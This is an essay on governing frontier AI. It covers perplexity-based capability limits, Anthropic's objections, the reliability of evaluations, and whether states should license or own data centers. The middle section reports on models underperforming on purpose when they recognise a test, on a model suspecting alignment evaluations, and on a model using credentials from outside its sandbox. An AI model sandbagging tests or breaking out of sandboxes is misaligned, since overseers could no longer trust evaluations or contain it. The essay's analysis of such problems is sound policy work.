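OpenAI has proposed a much simpler measure. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

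Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads "The cup fell off the" and the next two words turn out to be "table and". The model had given "table" a probability of 1/2 and then gave "and" a probability of 1/8. Perplexity is the geometric mean of one over each probability:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

Here the perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, or 4, so the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model might have given the two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, for a perplexity of 2.5. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss from the scaling laws, so Pachocki proposes regulating by the quantity researchers have used all along to measure training efficiency.

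Pachocki argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a huge amount of text. Better prediction should then bring many kinds of new abilities, including ones nobody has thought to test for. On OpenAI's test text, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of roughly 0.99, and the company's latest models score below 0.8 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

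Most of that fall is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a line with one bend to OpenAI's data for 13 models, measured on held-out text from the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 would take about four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

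For a state worried about smaller clusters, a large advantage of limiting perplexity rather than FLOP is that the limit would not weaken as pre-training became more efficient, so nobody would have to estimate g. If a developer finds a method that needs a tenth of the compute, the FLOP count falls but the perplexity of the finished model stays the same.

Pachocki has not said where the first limit should be. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), a commentary with the same title as the OpenAI essay, the education writer Stephen Downes concludes that the plan amounts to having no limits. That conclusion seems premature for an opening proposal, but the limit can't cover any facility until it has a number.

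### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it depends only on pre-training. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and can make a model far more capable while barely changing the loss.

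The best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The table uses figures from Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 show a smaller effect, with nearly the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

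The other two objections are about how developers would respond to a limit. A developer could change its training so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed just as useful, at almost no cost. And a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against their developers' intentions. According to another Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) highlights a related point in Kaplan's essay, that companies held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

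Outsiders can't reproduce the scores. According to a reference page on *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. Still, few people would dispute that o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the same effect with models anyone can download. The study took 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 and fitted their scores on Epoch AI's index to their release dates and the perplexity of their underlying pre-trained models. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models over the same period. About half of the progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%) would therefore have continued under a cap.

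If the result holds for closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Developers who could no longer improve pre-training would also put more effort into everything else, and we can't tell from the historical data how much that would achieve.

Comparing companies is also awkward because each developer splits words into tokens differently. If a model treats a word as one token and gives it a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16. If another model splits the same word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, the word is just as unlikely but the perplexity is 4. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*), so Anthropic's models would seem closer to any shared limit than they are. OpenAI employees quickly said that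 they could adjust for this, and Ivanov did so.

Deliberate gaming is harder to fix. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any word with a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives, unless a developer sabotages it. A regulator should probably assume that some developers will, because their data centers are at stake.

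Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although almost three years of progress separate them. A regulator relying mainly on perplexity would have seen hardly any change in that time. A model that does better than a perplexity limit is almost certainly capable, but one that does worse isn't necessarily safe to exempt, and the same is true of a facility below a size cutoff.

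Kaplan would track loss alongside an index of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Faisal reports that independent auditors would work inside the companies to check the figures. These measurements are better, but all except loss depend on testing finished models, and those tests have their own problems.

### Whether the tests can be trusted

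Tests of ability measure whether a model can do something when it tries, such as break into a well-defended network, while tests of conduct measure whether it would do so when it shouldn't. Deciding which facilities are covered mainly requires tests of ability, because conduct belongs to one particular version of a model, and anyone with the weights can change it with a little further training. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that such training removes the controls a developer has built into the model itself.

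Passing a capability test is stronger evidence than failing one. A model that breaks into the practice network has the ability to do so. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. It may also have failed on purpose. Mehta cites experiments from 2024 in which leading models underperformed when they recognised that they were being tested. A rule that exempts developers whose models fail the test therefore relies on the weaker evidence.

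Tests can also miss an ability that appears only when a model runs for longer, without any further training. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts. A test therefore has to allow at least as much running time as a determined attacker could use.

The result also depends on who runs the test and what they can see. Mehta would weight each hour of testing by the tester's access, with full weight for someone who can inspect the model's internals and a fifth for someone who can only type questions into it. 1,000 hours of outside testing through a chat window would then count as 200 hours with full access. These weights are placeholders, but the principle seems right. A developer that would lose control of its sites if the model passed would have a strong incentive to give outside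 testers only a chat window.

Tests of conduct are less reliable than tests of capability. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of conduct, in 96% of cases. If a model nearly always suspects it is in such a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

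Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). Its output also included suspicions of being in a test more often than that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The lower rate probably reflects both better behaviour and better detection of tests, but we can't tell from the two figures how much each contributed.

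The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2's suspicions changed its behavior, and it has little bearing on tests of ability. A working attack still works if the model suspected a test while writing it. Suspicion undermines an ability test only if the model has a reason to hold back. A law could create that reason, since a model might want to spare its developer or itself from a restriction, but there is no direct evidence yet of a model holding back in response to a law.

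Pachocki expects today's main methods of checking conduct to get worse as perplexity falls, and models to become more aware of being tested. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, has argued more generally that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role governments and companies expect of them. Governments have nonetheless given them that role. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed safety commitments that depend on tests to show when a model has become too risky.

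On this evidence, a government has good reason to extend coverage to a developer after a passed capability test, but little reason to exempt one after a failed test. It could rely on a failure more if its own staff had run the test with full access and plenty of running time. Such testing would cost far more than reading a power meter, and the government would already have to know about the developer.

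### What a government would have to show

Two legislative proposals from the autumn of 2026, both from Anthropic or its chief executive, set different conditions for government action. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. To block a model, the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The companies' outside evaluators would not need a licence. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

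The word "imminent" makes that test hard to meet. A capability test can show that a model would help someone attack a water system, but not that anyone is about to. The expected-harm method could quantify the risk, but a company's lawyers would quickly discover that the inputs were guesses. A government could therefore lose the case even with good evidence of a dangerous capability. Because the bill applies to models, the case would often start after the training run was over and the weights had been saved.

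Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His outline would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators in their offices. It would also let the government block a training run for being risky, a much lower bar than an imminent catastrophe. The evidence would presumably come from the risk assessments and the evaluators' findings.

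If the government acts before a training run, it avoids the problem of weights that already exist but has to rely on a forecast. It could show that the developer's last model came close to a dangerous ability and that the next run would use far more compute or a better method, but this wouldn't establish what the next model would do. Even OpenAI's chief scientist doesn't claim to know which abilities will appear at the next level of perplexity. A statute would have to specify how likely the harm must be before officials could act, and whether a court could overrule them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has already called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

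OpenAI's principle puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a developer must demonstrate adequate safeguards before going past a threshold, the government doesn't have to prove danger, and doubt about the tests counts against the developer rather than in its favour. Because tests seem to miss abilities often, who bears the burden may matter more than which test is used. The principle also gives developers a reason to provide access, since they no longer benefit from a test that nobody can trust.

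None of these designs would cover a facility itself, and none deals well with a small cluster that catches up. Amodei's outline includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successor. The wait would not apply to a developer that reproduces last year's dangerous ability on 10,000 chips, because its model would not be much stronger than existing ones. If efficiency improves 10× a year, the compute this developer needs falls by about 43% while the leader waits 90 days.

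## Should the state use the same test to own a facility as to license one?

The state should usually use different tests for owning and licensing a facility. A license costs little to impose and a regulator can lift it, so a rough test is good enough, even if it covers many harmless sites. A state that buys a data center spends billions and can't easily undo the purchase, so it needs better evidence about that particular site. Most published proposals for state ownership don't address this choice because they focus on companies or training runs instead of sites.

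### What the ownership proposals would take

On June 18, 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would impose a one-time tax on AI companies, paid in new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund, which would then own half the company. If the company issued more shares later, it would owe the fund an equal number. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on each company's board. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% yearly payout would give everyone in America more than $1,000.

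The bill requires a company to hand over shares if its AI businesses take in more than $200 million a year. One such business is running AI data centers, which include any site above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or a very dense power supply. Twenty megawatts is enough to power about 14,500 H100s. This size threshold doesn't determine which companies must hand over shares, because a smaller site also counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale, and a company can qualify through its models, chips or robots instead.

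The bill also accounts for gains in training efficiency. Developing or selling a model counts as an AI business if training took at least 10^25 operations, and the Treasury secretary must adjust that threshold every year as training methods improve. If efficiency rose 10× a year, the threshold would fall to 10^23 after two years. The bill doesn't explain how to measure efficiency, but a bad estimate would do little damage, because the $200 million test would still protect small companies.

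In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders wants the public to share the wealth from AI and to have the votes to block harmful decisions. A test based on receipts serves the first aim even as training methods improve, since a company that earns $200 million from a small cluster still hands over half its shares. It works less well for the second, because a developer could train a dangerous model on a small cluster, sell nothing and stay outside the law. The bill also forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competing companies, which seems to rule out making them all pause together.

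In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the state should nationalize whole companies. Ackerman objects that a few very rich people control the technology, and attacks Anthropic's draft bill for letting regulators intervene only when a model risks harming more than 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage. Both objections are reasons to nationalize a company regardless of the size of its facilities.

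Under the Atomic Energy Commission, the public owned the sites and contractors ran them. *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, by the former deputy energy secretary Poneman, describes the modern version. Companies and universities operate the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, with about 95,000 contractor staff under some 14,000 federal officials. Under the same arrangement for AI, the government would own the building and the chips and hire a developer to train models there. Poneman wants the laboratories to support AI development but thinks it is too late for any government to monopolise it.

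Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot project and eventually carry out all the largest training runs at one cluster. Belfield rates this option as more legitimate and safer than a private or purely national project, but less feasible than either. The project would cover training runs larger than any before, so the size cutoff would rise as the largest runs grow. Belfield concedes that major algorithmic improvements would greatly weaken the case for the project.

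*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes the most explicit size cutoff. A single international facility would have the sole right to train models above a set amount of computing power, and a global moratorium would stop everyone else. But if nobody knows how to make such a model safe, public ownership doesn't make it safer. Sanders and Casar take that view further in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would forbid any person or entity to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks.

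None of these proposals would have the state own every cluster above a stated size and leave the smaller ones private. MAGIC comes closest, but it would limit training compute, not cluster size, and would build a new facility instead of taking over existing ones. Scher and colleagues do propose a cluster limit, of 16 H100s, but governments would only monitor the clusters above it, not own them.

### The case against ownership

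The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes all state ownership, including partial stakes. Its author, Adam Thierer, argues that competing companies discover which methods and products work, and that officials would replace this process with political choices. Some of today's leading AI firms were unknown to the public a few years ago. He also argues that companies with a state owner would work to please politicians. He points out that the Trump administration has already used a special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. A government with the same hold over AI companies could influence the political content of their models' answers. Thierer would instead rely on broad taxes or generally applicable regulation.

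The worry about political pressure is serious, especially for models that millions of people use. But much of the argument also counts against licensing. Thierer lists licensing among the harms of nationalization, and one of the main historical examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled the routes and prices of American airlines. The economist Alfred Kahn concluded that the industry had captured the board so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help. The airlines were regulated private companies, so the example gives no reason to prefer a licence to ownership. Taxes would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

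Ownership also gives the state a financial interest in the companies it regulates. President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes in AI companies, and Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. The government would profit from helping the company grow. Latitude Media sees a similar conflict over electricity, because the government regulates the grid and would own part of the companies that most need power from it.

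Like any owner of a large site, the state would have a reason to overestimate efficiency gains. A higher estimate would lower the cutoff, and the state could use the lower cutoff to take over a rival. An independent agency could make the estimate instead, but this would help only if the agency could resist the government that funds it.

### How the two differ

Anyone who finances a data center wants to know beforehand who will own it. Investors can tell from a size cutoff before construction, but under a capability test they find out only after someone has paid for the building and trained a model there. This matters much less for a licence, because a company that unexpectedly needs one keeps its building and its income. For ownership, a size cutoff is therefore fairer to investors, but the size of the purchase is a reason for the state to wait for the results of a capability test.

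Full compensation would ease the conflict, since an owner who expects a fair price can tolerate a late decision. The price depends on what the state takes. Belfield thinks buying the leading companies would cost trillions, and that taking them without payment would meet strong legal and political opposition. A site with a million H100s would cost $35 billion at Colossus's price per chip. But the staff, the methods and perhaps the model weights would stay with the company, which could train its next model elsewhere.

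Sanders would avoid payment by making the transfer a tax. "We're not buying it. We're getting it," he said, according to Fortune (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) warns that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill's constitutionality. A year in court would matter little to a fund that exists to pay dividends, but a great deal to a state trying to contain a capability that takes only a tenth as much compute to train by the end of that year.

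A state that nationalizes a laboratory and later changes its mind can sell its shares more easily than it can hand back a laboratory that still works well. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that a nationalized Chinese laboratory could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to chips. State-run computing also falls behind new hardware. Poneman writes that the Energy Department has traditionally developed supercomputers in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD now release a new AI chip every year. At the recent growth rate of 1.6× a year, performance per chip rises about 17-fold in six years.

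The costs of the two possible mistakes can go into a simple formula. Let p be the chance that a site will produce a dangerous model, H the harm that covering the site would prevent in that case, and c the cost of covering it. Covering the site is worthwhile if:

p > c / H

Suppose H is $100 billion. If a licence costs $5 million in tests and paperwork, the state should require one whenever p is above 0.005%. If the state has to pay $3.5 billion for the site, it should take ownership only if p is above 3.5%.

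That comparison still overstates the case for ownership, because it assumes that a licence would prevent none of the harm. If a licence would prevent $80 billion of it, buying the site prevents only the remaining $20 billion, and p has to be above 17% to justify buying it. These figures are invented and leave out the benefits of a private site, but they show why the two tests should differ. The state has to ask whether a site might be dangerous when deciding whether to require a licence, and how dangerous it would remain with a licence when deciding whether to own it.

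### Three facilities from 2027 to 2031

In an invented case, Facility A is the largest site in the country, with a million H100s. B has 100,000 and C has 10,000. In January 2027, A becomes able to train a model with a dangerous ability, X, in 100 days, the longest a private run may last. Nobody adds chips, and all three sites benefit equally from better methods.

B can train X once the compute needed has fallen tenfold, and C once it has fallen a hundredfold. If efficiency improves 3× a year, B can train X from February 2029 and C from March 2031. At 10× a year, the dates are January 2028 and January 2029.

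The state tries three triggers:

- The fixed cutoff stays at 500,000 H100s.
- The indexed cutoff starts at 500,000 and falls to a third of its previous level each January, because the state assumes a gain of 3× a year.
- The capability trigger covers a site from the January after a model trained there demonstrates X. Each site trains X in the first year it can, and its owner submits the model for testing.

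| Actual gain per year | | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Sites able to train X | A | A | A, B | A, B | A, B, C | – |
| 3× | Fixed cutoff covers | A | A | A | A | A | Misses B from 2029 and C in 2031 |
| 3× | Indexed cutoff covers | A | A | A, B | A, B | A, B, C | None |
| 3× | Capability trigger covers | None | A | A | A, B | A, B | Misses each site in its first year |
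| 10× | Sites able to train X | A | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C | – |
| 10× | Fixed cutoff covers | A | A | A | A | A | Misses B from 2028 and C from 2029 |
| 10× | Indexed cutoff covers | A | A | A, B | A, B | A, B, C | Misses B in 2028, and C in 2029 and 2030 |
| 10× | Capability trigger covers | None | A | A, B | A, B, C | A, B, C | Misses each site in its first year |

The index does well at 3× only because the state guessed the rate correctly. If the state had divided the cutoff by ten each year and the actual gain was 3×, the index would have covered B a year too early and C two years too early. A licensing rule would then have put two companies through some unnecessary tests, while an ownership rule would have made the state spend about $3.9 billion on two sites that couldn't yet train X.

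The capability trigger is late for every site at both rates, and it never covers C if C's owner keeps the model secret. But it is the only one of the three that depends on what a site is used for. If B spent all five years answering customers' questions and trained nothing, the index would still cover it from 2029, but the capability trigger would not cover it at all.

Buying a site also takes time. If the state needs a year to acquire A, it takes possession in January 2028. If training efficiency improves 10× a year, B can train X that same month, so the state never has X to itself.

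### Combining the triggers

A state could use size to decide whom to examine and a test to decide what happens next. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, roughly follows this approach. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to join an Energy Department testing program and hand over code, data and weights on request. The department would also draw up options for Congress in case superintelligence seemed likely, including "potential nationalization", but state ownership would need a separate decision.

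The filter would have missed DeepSeek's R1, which fell below the threshold at an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Lowering the threshold would fix that for a while, but under the bill a new definition takes effect only after a joint resolution becomes law. The department would have to update its recommendations every year and account for better algorithms, but those updates wouldn't change the threshold.

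Congress could reverse the default so that the cluster-size cutoff falls every year unless lawmakers stop it. Judging by the formula above, this seems reasonable for licensing but reckless for ownership.

Scheduled reviews are another addition. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends three triggers for reports inside a government-run project: a fixed interval such as a quarter, a set increase in effective compute, and the appearance of any listed ability. Company frameworks have put the set increase at 2× (OpenAI), 4× (Anthropic) and 6× (Google DeepMind). With the same chips and runs of the same length, if better methods raise effective compute 3× a year, it doubles every seven or eight months. At 10× a year, it doubles in less than four months. A 6× increase takes about 20 months at the slower rate and nine at the faster one, so a quarterly deadline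 would usually trigger a report first.

A review can still end with a report that nobody acts on. To address this, Hastings-Woodhouse would give a board legal power to stop the training of a new model, and would set the level for reporting an ability well below the level for a pause. That suits a project the state already runs. For private sites, a licence that expires unless the developer passes the next review would have a similar effect, because training would stop if nobody acted.

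An article in The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will move towards control in stages. The government would first demand information, then require permission for some training and releases, and then tie companies to classified work and secure facilities. It would seriously consider a takeover only if those stages failed or a crisis occurred. The country is still near the beginning of this sequence. The article says an executive order from June 2026 rejected licensing and instead created a voluntary 30-day process for companies to show the government new models before release.

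If the state takes ownership only as a last step, a dangerous model may already have spread. A state could reduce that risk by requiring strong protection of model weights as a condition of the first licence. If a developer repeatedly failed security inspections, the state would have a reason to take over the site that didn't depend on its size or on predicting what the next model could do. The developer could also foresee the takeover and prevent it by improving its security.

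### When control of sites is no longer enough

Suppose someone steals the weights of A's model in 2027. The owners of B and C then have X without training it, and the dates in the table no longer matter. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to stop theft by a determined state without government help. The government can provide that help without owning the facility. An intelligence agency can advise a private company, and a licence can set the standard the company must meet.

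Governments can also act on the release of a model without owning a data center. The Cairo Review describes how the US government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026 because it believed users had a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions, and the article concludes that nobody has settled who has the authority to decide.

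Distillation is harder to stop than theft, because the person doing it may be a paying customer. *Keep the Future Human* proposes to count the teacher's training compute as part of the student's. Under that rule, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen student would count for more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP, instead of the less than 10^21 used in its final training pass. But a developer could conceal which model it used as the teacher. The rule would work best when the teacher is a new, unreleased model with records of every query.

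Controls on chips also cover the small clusters that an ownership rule leaves out. Belfield suggests a registry with a unique number for each advanced chip, a record of every sale and random audits. Under this system, companies that refused oversight couldn't buy enough chips for a large training run. Hastings-Woodhouse raises the possibility that the president could use the Defense Production Act to direct so much computing power to a government project that private developers couldn't train frontier models. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this.

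A registry shows who has the chips but not how they are used. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that regulators would need data center owners to report which models they host, and that this raises privacy concerns. To address these concerns, Belfield proposes anonymous usage reports, which could include coded challenges sent to random chips. A late reply might mean that the chip was being used for an undeclared training run, but the auditor would learn nothing else about its work. Chips that companies bought before the registry began would remain uncovered for as long as they kept working.

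The delay that chip control can provide also depends on how fast training efficiency improves. In the invented case, a 100-day run to train X in January 2031 takes about 12,300 H100s if efficiency has improved 3× a year. A registry could plausibly keep track of clusters that size. If efficiency has improved 10× a year, the run takes 100 H100s, and the state would have to monitor ordinary server rooms, regardless of who owned A.
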